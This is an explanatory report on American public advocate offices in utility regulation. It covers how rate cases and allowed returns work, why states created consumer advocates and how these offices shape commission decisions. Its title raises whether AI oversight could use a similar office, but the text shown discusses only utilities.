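# Public advocate offices: what they achieve in utility regulation and whether AI oversight could use one

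## What is a public advocate office, and what is a rate case?

A public advocate office is a permanent body authorized by statute to represent the public, or part of it, before a regulator. In the United States, most of these offices work in utility regulation, representing people who buy electricity, gas, water or telephone service from a company they cannot easily avoid. Their names vary by state (consumer counsel, people's counsel, ratepayer advocate), but they share the same core job. When a utility asks its state regulator for permission to charge more, the office examines the request and argues for lower rates. Most of the evidence about public advocate offices comes from this work, so any assessment of whether a similar office could help elsewhere, such as in overseeing AI companies, has to start with utility regulation.

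### Why utilities have regulators

Most sellers who overcharge lose their customers to a rival. An electricity company has little to fear on that score. A rival would first have to build its own network of poles, wires and substations at enormous cost, while the existing company can connect one more house for very little. Economists call such a business a natural monopoly: it makes sense for a single firm to serve an area, and that firm could then charge far more than the service costs. Stein (2012), in *Perilous Proxies*, a law review study of consumer representation, traces the American response back to Massachusetts, which set up a board of railroad commissioners in 1869. Wisconsin began to set utility rates by administrative process in 1907, and almost every other state had followed by 1921. The arrangement leaves the company in private hands and gives the state control of its prices.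 It still matters to most Americans: investor-owned utilities serve almost three-quarters of retail electricity consumers, according to Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*

The regulator is usually a utility commission of three to seven members who serve terms of four to six years. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026), a guide for state energy officials, explains that the governor appoints the members in most states and voters elect them in eleven. Commissions also rule on mergers and long-term plans, but their central task is to set rates.

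### What a rate case decides

A rate case is a proceeding, similar to a trial, in which a commission sets the rates a utility may charge. The utility usually starts it, because its costs have risen and it cannot raise its rates any other way. It files its accounts and its experts' testimony. The regulator's staff and any other parties, who are called intervenors, can demand documents, present their own experts and cross-examine the utility's. The parties' filings make up the record, the evidence on which the commission must base its decision and which a court reviews on appeal. The process generally takes eight to 12 months, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The parties often shorten it by negotiating a settlement, which they then ask the commission to approve.

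The commission first has to decide how much money the utility may collect in a year. Regulators call this total the revenue requirement, and the formula for it, as in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a training text from the commissioners' national association, is short:

**Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)**

Operating costs are things like wages, repairs and fuel. Depreciation is the year's share of the cost of equipment that is wearing out. The company recovers both, and its taxes, without any mark-up. Its profit comes out of the last term. The rate base is the invested capital on which the utility may earn a return: roughly, what its plant originally cost, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid for. The rate of return is the percentage that the commission allows on that capital, and it has to cover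 two groups of investors, the lenders and the shareholders:

**Rate of return = (share of debt × interest rate) + (share of equity × allowed return on equity)**

The interest rate is largely a matter of fact, since it is set in the company's loan agreements. No contract sets the return to shareholders, so the allowed return on equity is an estimate of what investors would require, and experts for the two sides can disagree widely about it. The utility is not guaranteed to earn that return. It will earn less if its costs run over, and may earn more until the next case if it trims them.

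Electric utilities were allowed an average return on equity of 9.84 per cent in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). Returns vary from case to case. The settlements that S&P Global (2026) listed that summer included one based on a 9.65 per cent return on equity for the electric business of MDU Resources in Montana, and one based on 9.275 per cent for the Berkshire Gas Company in Massachusetts. Equity made up 54 per cent of Berkshire's capital, and its settlement allowed an overall return of 7.25 per cent on a rate base of $179.5 million, or about $13 million a year. If the rest of its capital was debt, the implied interest rate is about 4.9 per cent.

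To see how these percentages affect a bill, suppose a utility has a rate base of $2 billion, financed half by debt at 5 per cent and half by equity, and 500,000 customers who all use the same amount of power. The commission is choosing between a return on equity of 9.8 per cent, which makes the overall rate of return 7.4 per cent, and one of 9.3 per cent, which makes it 7.15 per cent.

| | Return on equity 9.8% | Return on equity 9.3% |
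|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $500 million | $500 million |
| Depreciation | $100 million | $100 million |
| Taxes | $52 million | $52 million |
| Return on the rate base | $148 million | $143 million |
| **Revenue requirement** | **$800 million** | **$795 million** |
| **Yearly bill per customer** | **$1,600** | **$1,590** |

Cutting the return on equity by half a percentage point saves each customer $10 a year, or 83 cents a month, before counting tax. The return on equity is profit after tax, and customers pay the company's income tax too. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a $5 million cut in profit also removes about $1.3 million in tax, which brings the saving to nearly $13 a year. No household would hire a lawyer to save that much, but the company has $5 million a year at stake and will hire several.

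The parties to a rate case dispute more than the return on equity. If an intervenor persuades the commission to remove $100 million of the invented company's plant from the rate base as wasteful, customers save $7.4 million a year on the return alone. Once the commission has settled the total customers will pay, it must also divide that total among households, shops and factories, so a smaller share for one class of customer means a larger share for another. Most cases end in some increase, but the utility typically gets only part of what it asked for. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) notes that about one electric rate case in ten in the 1980s ended with no change or a cut.

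### Why the commission cannot be the customers' advocate

Customers need their own advocate because the state commission that regulates the utility must also protect its investors. The law requires commissioners to set rates that are "just and reasonable" for both groups. A 2026 report by the think tank Aii describes the two most important Supreme Court rulings on this standard. *Bluefield Water Works v. Public Service Commission* held that a utility must have the chance to earn as much as other businesses of similar risk. *FPC v. Hope Natural Gas* held that rates are judged by their end result, so regulators need not follow any single formula. A commission that sought only the lowest possible bill would break the law, and investors would stop paying for new power lines.

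A commission can lawfully choose from a wide range of rates. In a 1998 court brief that Fremeth and colleagues cite, New Mexico's commission described a "zone of reasonableness" between rates so low that they confiscate the utility's assets and rates so high that they extort money from consumers, and it claimed great discretion within that zone. Where a decision lands may well depend on who argues before the commission, and the utility always does. William Barvick, who wrote about Missouri's commission in 1978 and whom Stein quotes, said that, strictly speaking, a commission determines the public interest rather than protects it. On that view, a commissioner is a kind of judge and cannot also act as counsel for one of the parties.

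States without a public advocate office rely on the commission itself to look after customers, and its staff test the utility's figures. But customers there have no publicly funded party whose only task is to take their side.

### The three marks of an office

According to Duncan and colleagues, every office created by a legislature has a mandate to represent consumers, is separate from the commission, and has a right to take part in cases and appeal the outcome.

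An office's mandate usually covers all of a utility's customers, though some statutes narrow it. Murphy and Sevel (2004), in *The Role of Utility Consumer Advocates in a Restructured Regulatory Environment*, found 34 offices that could represent every class of customer. Ten more could represent only households, or households along with farms and small businesses. Offices represent customers as a group and seldom represent individuals.

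An advocate office's separation from the utility commission depends more on control than on location. The advocates' professional body, the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates (NASUCA), says in its *Constitution of the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates* (2021) that an office must be independent of the commission in setting policy, hiring and firing, and managing its money. The two can still share space and support staff. In 2004, a number of offices shared a building with the commission, and some shared clerical staff. States vary widely in who appoints the head of the office and who funds it.

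The right to take part means the office does not have to ask permission. RMI's *Public Advocate* (2025), a policy guide from an energy think tank, notes that most offices have a statutory right to intervene and standing in every case before the commission, which other intervenors lack. Like any litigant, the office can then demand documents, call witnesses and question the company's witnesses. The head of North Carolina's office told Duncan and colleagues that his staff send out hundreds of requests for information in a single rate case. Delaware's law goes further and gives the advocate the same access to a utility's records as the commission has.

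Wyoming's experience shows why the right to appeal matters. Until 2003, its commission assigned some of its own staff to argue for consumers. Denise Parrish, then deputy administrator of the separate office that replaced this team, told Murphy and Sevel that the team had lost a couple of cases it should have won and could do nothing about them, because commission employees could not appeal its decisions. A candidate for governor campaigned on the issue, and the state created the independent office. Alaska's advocacy section was much less independent than this office when Murphy and Sevel wrote. It was part of the commission, appeared at hearings when the chair directed it to, and could not appeal, but their survey still included it.

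Scholars call public advocate offices proxy advocates, because an official argues on behalf of people who cannot easily appear themselves. The political scientist William Gormley, whom Stein also quotes, described the idea this way: "you set a bureaucrat to catch a bureaucrat." The office has powers in a hearing, but it can only give evidence and recommendations to another agency, which makes the decision and can reject them if it can justify doing so.

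### Bodies that look similar

A public advocate office exists to push policy in one direction. People often mistake it for an ombudsman, who helps individuals in their dealings with officials and may investigate a complaint and publicise a failing, but is not supposed to take a side on policy. Stein records that Russell Long, chairman of a Senate subcommittee, made this mistake in 1977 while discussing a federal advocate for rail users. Colorado's statute separates the two roles by forbidding the consumer counsel to become a party to an individual's complaint against a utility. The separation is less clear elsewhere. All the offices in the 2004 survey accepted complaints, and they commonly tried to mediate between the customer and the company.

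A public advocate office takes sides, and will argue that a utility's request is too high even if the request is honest, lawful and well documented. An inspector general, by contrast, looks for fraud and misconduct and does not ordinarily take sides in policy arguments.

Commission staff are harder to tell apart from the office, because some of them also testify in rate cases. Advisory staff work for the commissioners and help them understand the evidence. Advocacy staff, in the states that have them, keep apart from the commissioners during a case and file their own testimony. Oregon assigns staff to one of these roles for each case, while Nevada assigns them permanently. Unlike the office, advocacy staff are supposed to represent the public interest as a whole, including the interests of investors. They may also be unable to sue the commission that employs them, as Wyoming found. Titles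 don't reliably distinguish staff from the office. North Carolina's "Public Staff" is the state's official consumer advocate and a separate agency from the commission.

A volunteer intervenor is a private group or person that joins a proceeding by choice rather than statutory duty, though its staff may be salaried professionals. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, and associations of factories that use a lot of power both intervene in rate cases. Such groups speak for their members' particular interests, and commissions have some discretion over whether to admit them. They can also skip cases that do not interest them or that they cannot afford. In some states, a nonprofit has features of both a volunteer intervenor and a public advocate office. Oregon's Citizens' Utility Board is a membership organisation, of a type that several states have chartered, and state law names it as the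 representative of residential customers. NASUCA admits a non-state body to full membership only if a state's law has specifically authorised it to represent consumers. Groups without that authority, including AARP, can join as associates or affiliates, according to a July presentation to the National Council on Electricity Policy (2026).

### How many offices there are, and how big

Because of these borderline cases, published counts differ by as many as 12 states. Fremeth and colleagues give the lowest count, finding that 33 states had created publicly funded advocates with rights to intervene and appeal. Their list leaves out Oregon and Wisconsin, where a citizens' utility board does the advocate's job, and Michigan, where the attorney general does. Murphy and Sevel counted 45 states, including 27 with separate offices, 15 with attorneys general and three with nonprofit boards. Stein also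 counted 45 but listed no advocate for Mississippi. Murphy and Sevel had discussed Mississippi's office among the others, though it represented consumers, utilities and the state at once.

The most recent figures also disagree slightly. Duncan and colleagues report that 44 states and the District of Columbia have an advocate and that five states have none, which leaves one state unaccounted for. They classify the offices as 30 state agencies, 13 divisions of attorneys general, 11 nonprofits and two arms of a legislature. The total is 56 because seven states have more than one office. NASUCA, which 16 state offices founded in Columbus, Ohio, in May 1979, counts members instead. In 2026 its website lists 63 members in one paragraph and 62 in another, spread over 45 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Barbados and Jamaica. Whichever count is used, all but five or six states have somebody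 legally appointed to argue for utility customers, and about two-thirds have an office that meets the strictest definition.

Nearly all these offices are small. In 2004 Murphy and Sevel put average funding at about $2 million a year, or 44 cents per resident, and average staff at about 18. Funding ranged from $188,000 to more than $13 million, and staff from three people to 165 at California's ratepayer advocate. Of the offices that supplied figures, 22 had fewer than ten employees. Fremeth and colleagues report that the average office in 2009 had a budget of $1 million to $2 million and 10 to 15 staff, and a 2016 policy brief from Canada's Ivey business school describes a typical office as having $2 million and 15 people.

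The 2026 guide by Duncan and colleagues gives public advocate offices an average budget of $4.2 million and a median of $2 million, with an average staff of 18 and a median of eight. The first edition, *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan and Eagles, 2021), printed the same numbers and took them from a 2020 database, so they describe the offices as they were about six years ago. The medians are the better guide, since a few large offices pull the averages up. By comparison, the median commission, which decides the case between the office and the utility, has 98 employees and a budget of $15 million in the 2026 guide.

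In the invented case above, half a point on the return on equity was worth $5 million a year, two and a half times the median office's entire budget. Duncan and colleagues call the offices chronically underfunded. Their judgement alone might carry less weight because the editor of the 2026 edition works for NASUCA, but regulators say the same. Kent Chandler, who chaired Kentucky's commission, told them, "I have never met a fully, adequately staffed consumer advocate office." Offices have the right to appear in every case, but limited funding means they appear in fewer. A small office may hire expert witnesses only for the biggest rate cases and stay out of proceedings that affect bills less directly.

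## Why did states create these offices?

Maryland created the first public advocate office in 1924, but most states waited another half-century to follow. Energy prices soared in the 1970s and households had nobody to argue for them, which is the usual explanation for the later wave. But households lacked a lawyer in every state, so that need doesn't explain which states created an office or why some acted 20 years before others.

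### From Maryland to the 1970s

Maryland's People's Counsel is the country's oldest utility consumer advocate, according to the Maryland State Archives' *People's Counsel*. Stein attributes its creation to concern about the growing power of utility companies. The office dealt with streetcar and toll bridge monopolies as well as gas and electricity, according to CoastTV's *The Maryland Office of People's Counsel celebrates 100 years* (2024). The 1924 statute required the counsel to appear before the commission in the public interest, but he was expected to use the commission's own experts and records.

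Few others tried the idea. Missouri had given a similar task to its commission's general counsel in 1923, without creating a separate office. The District of Columbia appointed a people's counsel in 1926, abolished the post in 1952 and brought it back in 1975. Indiana created an office in the 1940s (Stein dates it to 1941, others to a law of 1945), and Rhode Island did so in 1966.

Electricity got cheaper for most of this period. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) describes how that changed in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1981, the price electric utilities paid for fuel nearly tripled after inflation, and the price of oil rose sixfold. Nuclear plants cost far more than their owners had planned. By 1980, electric utilities were asking for about $11 billion in rate increases, more than ten times the 1970 figure. Many commissions also let companies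 pass on fuel costs automatically, without a full rate case, so bills rose even faster.

Holburn and Vanden Bergh date the laws that created independent advocates in 31 states:

| Period | States that passed a law |
|---|---|
| 1970–73 | New York (1970); Kentucky (1972); Massachusetts, Montana (1973) |
| 1974–79 | Florida, New Jersey (1974); Connecticut (1975); Hawaii, Ohio, Pennsylvania (1976); Alabama, Missouri, North Carolina, Utah (1977); Delaware, South Carolina (1978) |
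| 1980–85 | Arkansas, West Virginia (1980); Georgia, Maine, Nevada, Vermont (1981); Arizona, Illinois, Iowa, Texas (1983); Colorado (1984); Oregon (1985) |
| 1987–94 | New Hampshire (1987); Kansas (1989); Tennessee (1994) |

They leave out California and Michigan, whose advocates they judged to lack independent or substantial powers. Four of the 31 states created their offices before the oil price rise of 1974, so that rise cannot be the whole explanation.

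Many people had also stopped trusting the commissions. Scholars of the time wrote about capture, in which a regulator drifts towards the interests of the organised groups it deals with. A commissioner who hears from a company's lawyers year after year, but seldom from its customers, may come to see most questions as the company does. A 1977 Senate committee study, which Stein cites, found "substantial evidence" that unequal representation was harming the work of federal agencies. Congress was trying out federal advocates in the same decade. Ohio's legislature gave a similar reason for its 1976 law, saying that residential customers had been "historically under-represented before utility regulatory agencies." Residential customers also could not pass a rate increase on to somebody else, as a factory can by raising its prices.

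### The argument from collective action

The standard case for a public advocate office holds even if commissioners are honest, attentive and independent of the utilities, because they can only weigh the evidence that somebody brings them. Katz and Schneider (2020), in *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate*, call customers' difficulty in supplying that evidence "a classic collective action problem", in which all customers would gain if somebody did the work, but none gains enough to do it alone.

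The invented utility from the previous section, with its 500,000 customers, shows how this happens. Half a percentage point on the return on equity costs each customer $10 a year before tax, or $5 million in total. Suppose a serious challenge, with a lawyer and a financial expert, costs $250,000 and has a one in ten chance of winning that half-point. The customers together can expect to gain $500,000 in the first year alone, twice what the challenge costs, but a single household can expect to gain only $1. In general, if *N* customers would each save *b* dollars with probability *p*, a challenge that costs *C* is worthwhile for the group when *N × p × b* is greater than *C*, but a household acting alone will pay for it only when *p × b* is greater than *C*. Rate cases often meet the first condition but almost never the second.

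Fifty cents from each household would cover the full cost of the challenge, but each household does best by letting the others pay. The commission sets one rate for all residential customers, so a household that gives nothing gets the same $10 as one that gives 50 cents, and one household's 50 cents will not decide whether the challenge goes ahead. Economists call this problem free riding. It gets worse as the group grows, because each contribution matters less and it is harder to notice who has not paid.

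Even a determined customer faces further obstacles. Katz and Schneider, who ran the advocate offices of Connecticut and Maine, point out that a rate case requires knowledge of administrative law, engineering and finance, and many hours in the hearing room. One customer's complaint may not be typical, and a customer who appears alone will struggle to represent the others. Before the advocacy laws, a commission could also refuse to let a consumer group take part, and a group that spent money arguing for admission had less left for the case.

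The utility has none of these difficulties. It is a single party with $5 million a year at stake, and it usually charges its customers for the cost of the case. A writer in a municipal law review complained in 1928 that the company would "spare no efforts as to lawyers, engineers, accountants and other experts" and then add the cost to its rates. *Rate Case Expense* (Bolgiano, 2025) finds that this is still true in nearly every American jurisdiction. Regulators treat the cost of a rate case as an ordinary operating expense, typically whether or not the utility wins, and they rarely cut it. The Supreme Court supported the practice in 1935, but suggested that it might treat an unfounded claim differently. In 1939 it upheld a state's refusal to allow such costs, but remarked that a utility should generally recover its fair expenses even when its existing rates are too high.

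Some states limit how much of their rate case costs utilities can recover from customers (Bolgiano 2025, state-by-state appendix). Connecticut has gone furthest. It bans companies with more than 75,000 customers from recovering any of these costs in cases that began in or after January 2024. A 2023 Colorado law required the state's commission to limit the costs, but the rule that the commission adopted in 2025 only allows it to do so, case by case. Arizona's commission allowed one water company to recover $500,000 of the $755,000 it requested. New Jersey has long split the cost evenly between investors and customers, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Maine bill proposes cap on rate case charges to utility customers*.

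These limits are exceptions, and the strictest are recent. When states were founding their offices, commissions saw little wrong with full recovery. In 1979, Arkansas's commission considered a proposal to reduce a telephone company's recovery in proportion to how much of its requested rate increase was refused. The commissioners acknowledged the "financial handicaps" of the consumer side but thought it improper to handicap the company equally. The District of Columbia's commission rejected a similar proposal in 2017. By then, the local electric company's costs for one case had passed $3.6 million, well above the median public advocate office's annual budget.

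So customers were already paying collectively for lawyers, but only for the utility's. With a public advocate office, customers or taxpayers also pay for lawyers to represent customers, and nobody can free ride because the money comes from a charge on the bill or a tax. Katz and Schneider note that in the District of Columbia and Vermont, the advocate can bill its costs to the utility, which adds them to its rates as it does its own costs.

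This is a good argument for having an office, but it explains less well why a particular state created one. Households had the same incentives in 1930 as in 1975, and in Idaho as in Ohio. If free riding stops households from hiring a lawyer, it should also stop them from organising a campaign for a law that would provide one, so somebody in the legislature had to want the office.

### What legislators had to gain

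In the late 1980s, the political scientist Mathew McCubbins and the economists Roger Noll and Barry Weingast offered a theory of why legislators might want such an office. Legislators hand decisions to agencies but cannot watch every ruling. They can, however, write procedures that make it easier for some groups to be heard than others, which the three called "stacking the deck". The favoured group then does much of the watching and complains when the agency strays. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later summary published under their joint pen name, McNollgast, treats such procedures as tools that elected officials use to shape the decisions of agencies, courts and even future elected officials.

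The theory does not fit every procedure. Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) examined a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors, on which the agency had to invite public comments. The agency responded more to doctors who stood to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. But anyone can comment on a proposed rule, and people with a lot to lose are likely to do it well. A public advocate office gives money and legal standing to only one side, so it should be a better test of the theory.

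Holburn and Vanden Bergh used the offices for that test, and added a drawback missing from the original theory. A legislature that creates an advocate gives up some control, because the new office will resist if the legislature later wants to change course. This loss should matter more to a government that expects to stay in power, since it can supervise the commission itself and adjust policy as conditions change. If a government expects to lose the next election, its successors would be the ones using that flexibility, perhaps to undo its policies. It should therefore be keener to create an office that will keep arguing for its supporters after it leaves power.

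They tested this on 46 states between 1970 and 1995, excluding Maryland and Indiana, which already had offices, and Nebraska and Minnesota, whose legislatures were nonpartisan for all or part of the period. Each state counted once a year until it passed a law, which left 526 usable observations and 31 adoptions. They then used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each circumstance changed a state's chance of adopting in a given year.

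They could not observe how safe a government felt, so they inferred it from the past six years. They multiplied the share of those years in which the governor's party had held the governorship by the average share of legislative seats that the current majority party had held. A party that held the governorship for two of the six years and averaged 55 per cent of the seats scores 0.18. A party that held the governorship throughout and averaged 75 per cent of the seats scores 0.75.

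| Circumstance | Estimated chance of adoption in a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline: average conditions, no united Democratic government | 2.6% |
| Democrats hold the governorship and legislature | 10.9% |
| The same, with the lowest possible security score (0) | 20.0% |
| The same, with the highest possible score (1) | 0.7% |
| Oil costs rise unusually fast* | 4.4% |
| Industry uses an unusually large share of electricity* | 7.4% |
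| Unusually urban population* | 7.8% |
| Unusually many states in the region already have an office* | 13.7% |

*One standard deviation above the average.

Holburn and Vanden Bergh conclude that adoption was a partisan matter and that Democrats were four times as likely to act, but their published coefficients imply that only insecure Democrats were much more likely to act than other governments. The 10.9 per cent figure assumes a security score of about 0.24. That is the average over all the observations, and the many without a united Democratic government count as zero. United Democratic governments averaged about 0.63, and at that score the coefficients imply a chance of about 3 per cent a year, barely above the baseline. For the two example governments above, if both were Democratic, the coefficients imply about 13 per cent and 2 per cent.

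The effect also depended on whom the office would represent. In 15 of the 31 states, the original law covered only residential customers, or residential and commercial ones. In the other 16, it also covered industry. When Holburn and Vanden Bergh modelled the two kinds separately, a one-standard-deviation rise in Democratic security cut the chance of creating an office that excluded industry by more than 80 per cent, but had no detectable effect on offices for all customers. They argue that factories, unlike households, can lobby whoever is in power, so a government that favours households has more reason to leave them an official defender.

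### Which explanation fits the record?

Both explanations predict a wave of new offices when bills soar. The model supports this, since the 1974 jump in oil prices raised the chance of adoption about two and a half times. The explanations differ on who gets an office. If legislatures were simply solving a collective action problem, the party in power and its prospects at the next election should not matter much. Help should go first to the customers who find it hardest to organise, and factories should not need help.

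The record fits the political explanation better on these points. Insecure Democratic governments were much more likely to create offices. Offices also went to groups with some political strength, not only to those in greatest need. States with more industry were more likely to create offices that served industry, although large industrial customers can afford their own lawyers. Urban states were more likely to create residential offices, although city dwellers should find it easier to organise than people scattered across the countryside.

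But neither explanation accounts for the residential result alone. An insecure government has a reason to protect its allies, and the collective action problem determines which allies need protection, including households, which cannot organize to protect themselves.

The evidence for the political half is weaker than the percentages suggest. Thirty-one adoptions are few for a model with 14 variables plus controls for year and region, and splitting them into groups of 15 and 16 leaves even fewer in each analysis. When Holburn and Vanden Bergh replaced their backward-looking score with the results of later elections, the effect generally disappeared. This may only be because politicians judge their prospects by the past, or it may be because the score measures something else, such as how hard the parties were competing for votes. A government in a close race might create an office because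 it is popular rather than to bind its successors, and it would probably choose one for residential customers, since they vote. The model cannot easily separate that motive from the one Holburn and Vanden Bergh propose.

The evidence from individual states is mixed. Louisiana and Mississippi, where one party was almost impossible to unseat in the 1970s, were two of the five states without an advocate in Stein's 2012 count. But Alabama's government was just as secure, with an average score of 0.98 for the decade, and it created an office in 1977.

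Whichever motive was stronger, legislators favor one group of customers when they pay for its lawyer through a public advocate office. An office for households, for example, can argue that factories should bear more of the utility's costs. Whether a group gets an office also depends on the right coalition holding power at the right time, so customers with an equally good claim may go without. Offices are hard to remove once they exist. Holburn and Vanden Bergh knew of no state that had repealed its law, though some had amended theirs. But the District of Columbia, which was outside their study, went without its people's counsel for 23 years.

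## How does an advocate change a regulator's decision?

Any customer can write to a utility commission to object to a rate increase, and the commission can usually decide the case without replying. A public advocate office joins the case as a party, so it can question the company, put evidence in the record and appeal the decision. It has no vote, but it influences commissioners by making some decisions easier to justify and others harder.

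### One case from filing to appeal

Most states handle rate cases similarly. The New Hampshire Office of the Consumer Advocate's *Participate in a PUC Proceeding*, a guide for the public, explains the steps in that state. Suppose the invented utility with 500,000 customers operates in New Hampshire. It asks for a 9.8 per cent return on equity and wants to add a $100 million substation project to its rate base. One household writes to the commission to complain that its bills are already too high. The public advocate office thinks 9.3 per cent is enough and suspects that the utility overpaid for the project.

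The utility files its new rates along with written testimony from its witnesses. The rates take effect after 30 days unless the commission suspends them and opens a rate case. If the commission opens a case, it schedules a first conference and sets a deadline for others to join. Anyone can send comments, but a person who wants to become a party must show that the case may affect their rights or other substantial interests. The advocate's office doesn't have to show this, because it has a right to take part in every case.

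As a party to the case, the office can read everything the utility has filed, including the confidential parts. New Hampshire's commission often keeps commercial and financial information from the public at a utility's request. For example, the office could see the prices in a substation contract even if they were blacked out in the public version, though it isn't allowed to disclose them.

The office can also send the utility written questions, known as data requests. It might ask for the bids the utility received, the cheaper designs its engineers rejected and the largest invoices. The utility must answer unless it persuades the commission that it need not. The household could ask the same questions by letter, but the utility could ignore them. Any proof that the utility overpaid is probably in its own files, which the household has no other way to get.

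The office then hires experts, who file written testimony of their own. On the return on equity, one common method starts from the shares of similar utilities:

**Return on equity = dividend yield + expected growth in dividends**

The utility's expert finds a yield of 4 per cent and expects growth of 5.8 per cent, which add up to 9.8 per cent. The office's expert accepts the yield but argues that 5.3 per cent is a more realistic growth forecast, which gives 9.3 per cent. The household can write that 9.8 per cent is greedy, but its letter gives the commission no other figure to adopt and no method to support one.

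Before the hearing, the parties exchange information and discuss a settlement in meetings they can attend even when the public cannot. At the hearing, each witness adopts their written testimony and takes questions. The office's lawyer can ask the utility's expert why he chose a particular growth forecast, and whether he used a lower one in his last case. His answers go into the transcript. The utility can cross-examine the office's expert too, which gives commissioners more reason to rely on her evidence than on a letter whose writer was never questioned. The parties then make closing arguments. In important cases they also file briefs citing the testimony that supports their side.

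The commission must issue its decision in writing. Anyone who wants to challenge it has 30 days to ask for a rehearing, and New Hampshire's Supreme Court will consider only arguments already made in a rehearing motion. State law lets anyone directly affected file such a motion, even a household that was never a party to the case. But that household would have no expert testimony or cross-examination of its own to cite.

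Appeal rules vary. Florida does not require a rehearing motion before every appeal, but a party can still forfeit an argument. Justia's *Florida Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a case about Duke Energy Florida's replacement power costs in which the state's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, lost because it had waived the arguments it made on appeal.

### Why commissioners cannot ignore the evidence

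Fremeth and colleagues trace an advocate's influence to the commission's duty to make decisions that have a reasonable basis in the evidence. Commissioners have to explain why they found one position more reasonable than the alternatives, and if they don't, a court may overturn the decision as arbitrary. State laws make this requirement explicit. *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) quotes California's law, which requires separate findings "on all issues material to the order or decision." Maine's law requires enough findings of fact to tell the parties and the public why the agency decided as it did.

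In the invented case, this duty helps the office in two ways. Without the office, the only expert evidence on the return on equity might be the utility's 9.8 per cent. Commissioners who thought that too high would need evidence for a lower figure, and their own staff would have to produce it. With the office's testimony in the record, they can choose 9.3 per cent, or a figure in between, and cite an expert who supports it. They can still choose 9.8 per cent, but then they have to explain why the office's expert was wrong.

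Fremeth and Holburn argue that regulators who know little about a company tend to approve what it proposes, because finding evidence against it takes time and skill. They tested this on American electric utilities between 1980 and 2000, when commissions approved 947 rate increases and 218 decreases in formal reviews. Commissions with longer-serving members or larger staffs were more likely to cut rates, less likely to grant increases, or both. The study tested the effect of regulators' knowledge, not of advocates' work, but it supports the idea that better information leads to lower rates, and most of an advocate's job is supplying information.

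Requiring a regulator to give reasons does not always change its decision, as a dispute in Florida shows. In 2021 the state's commission approved a settlement that let Florida Power & Light raise its rates over at least four years. Volunteer groups appealed. In *Floridians Against Increased Rates, Inc. v. Gary F. Clark* (Couriel, 2023), the state's Supreme Court found that the commission had given no basis for "meaningful judicial review" and sent the case back. In March 2024 the commission issued a supplemental order that addressed 15 disputed issues and left the settlement unchanged.

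The groups appealed again and lost in July 2025, in *Florida Rising, Inc. v. Florida Public Service Commission* (Sasso, 2025, text published by FindLaw). The court will uphold the commission if enough evidence supports its factual findings and it gives a reasoned explanation for a policy choice within its powers. The justices refused to reweigh the evidence and wrote that they would defer to the commission on a factual dispute "even if we would have reached a different conclusion."

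The settlement had taken effect in January 2022 and was well into its fourth year by the time of this ruling. The first appeal had given customers a fuller explanation but had not changed their bills. An advocate therefore has the best chance of changing a decision by presenting evidence to the commissioners before they decide. A court can make them address that evidence, but it will seldom choose a different rate.

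### How much did the advocate change in Illinois?

Fremeth and colleagues use an Illinois rate case to illustrate how an advocate can change a regulator's decision. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an electric utility, asked for another $337 million a year, with a return on equity of 11.0 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board, a nonprofit that Illinois law charters to represent residential customers, hired an independent expert, who used a different valuation method and testified that the return should be substantially lower. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19 per cent, but the commission went lower and allowed 10.045 per cent. The commission commented on the value of the Board's approach but did not adopt the Board's figure, which Fremeth and colleagues do not report.

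The staff's recommendation alone would have produced 0.81 points of the 0.955-percentage-point cut, so the Board cannot simply be credited with all of it. Only the other 0.145 points, about 15 per cent of the cut, needed a justification beyond agreeing with the staff. For the invented utility, with $1 billion of shareholders' capital, the full cut would save customers about $9.6 million a year before tax, and the part beyond the staff's proposal about $1.5 million.

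The Board's effect could have been larger or smaller than that. Without the Board, the commissioners might have chosen the midpoint between the company's and the staff's figures, 10.595 per cent, in which case the Board's evidence would account for 0.55 points of the cut. Or they might have gone below the staff's figure for reasons of their own. Nobody can observe what they would have decided without the Board, so researchers compare many cases across states with and without advocates.

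Besides the return on equity, the Board challenged many of the company's claimed costs, including operations, maintenance and depreciation. The commission accepted some of these challenges and rejected others.

### Effects outside the hearing room

An advocate may also affect cases that never reach a hearing. Fremeth and colleagues argue that a utility with an advocate watching has more reason to control its costs and less reason to ask for a rate increase. A commission cannot easily check whether a utility needs everything it buys, so the utility can overspend and expect customers to pay. Suppose a utility wants a control room that costs $20 million more than necessary. If the advocate has a one in four chance of persuading the commission to exclude the extra cost from rates, shareholders face the same chance of having to pay it themselves. Managers might then choose a plainer control room,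 and the utility could file its next rate case later or ask for a smaller increase.

Such savings are hard to measure because a cost the utility never incurred doesn't appear in a rate case. A company could also delay its next rate request by cutting useful maintenance, and customers might pay for that later. Advocate offices have fixed budgets and tend to concentrate on larger utilities, so a small company has less reason to expect a challenge.

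Some offices can ask the regulator to open a case that the utility would rather avoid. Maine's statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Public Advocate petition the commission to review a utility's rates or service. Fremeth and colleagues say advocates rarely get a commission to open a review this way, because they first have to show that the utility is earning too much.

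The Maine advocate also reports every year to the governor and the legislative committee responsible for utilities, and can recommend changes for the legislature to make. If the advocate warns of a problem, legislators can investigate the commission or change its powers. Commissioners who want to avoid this have a reason, besides the possibility of a court appeal, to take the advocate's evidence seriously.

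### What the office can trade in a settlement

An office can also lower rates by settling. A contested case takes time and money and could end in a poor result or an appeal, so the utility may accept lower rates to avoid one. In the invented case, the utility wants 9.8 per cent and the office wants 9.3 per cent, and both might prefer a guaranteed 9.5 per cent to an uncertain ruling. Settling also spares the commission a long hearing and makes an appeal less likely. The settlement may include arrangements that the commission would not have devised itself.

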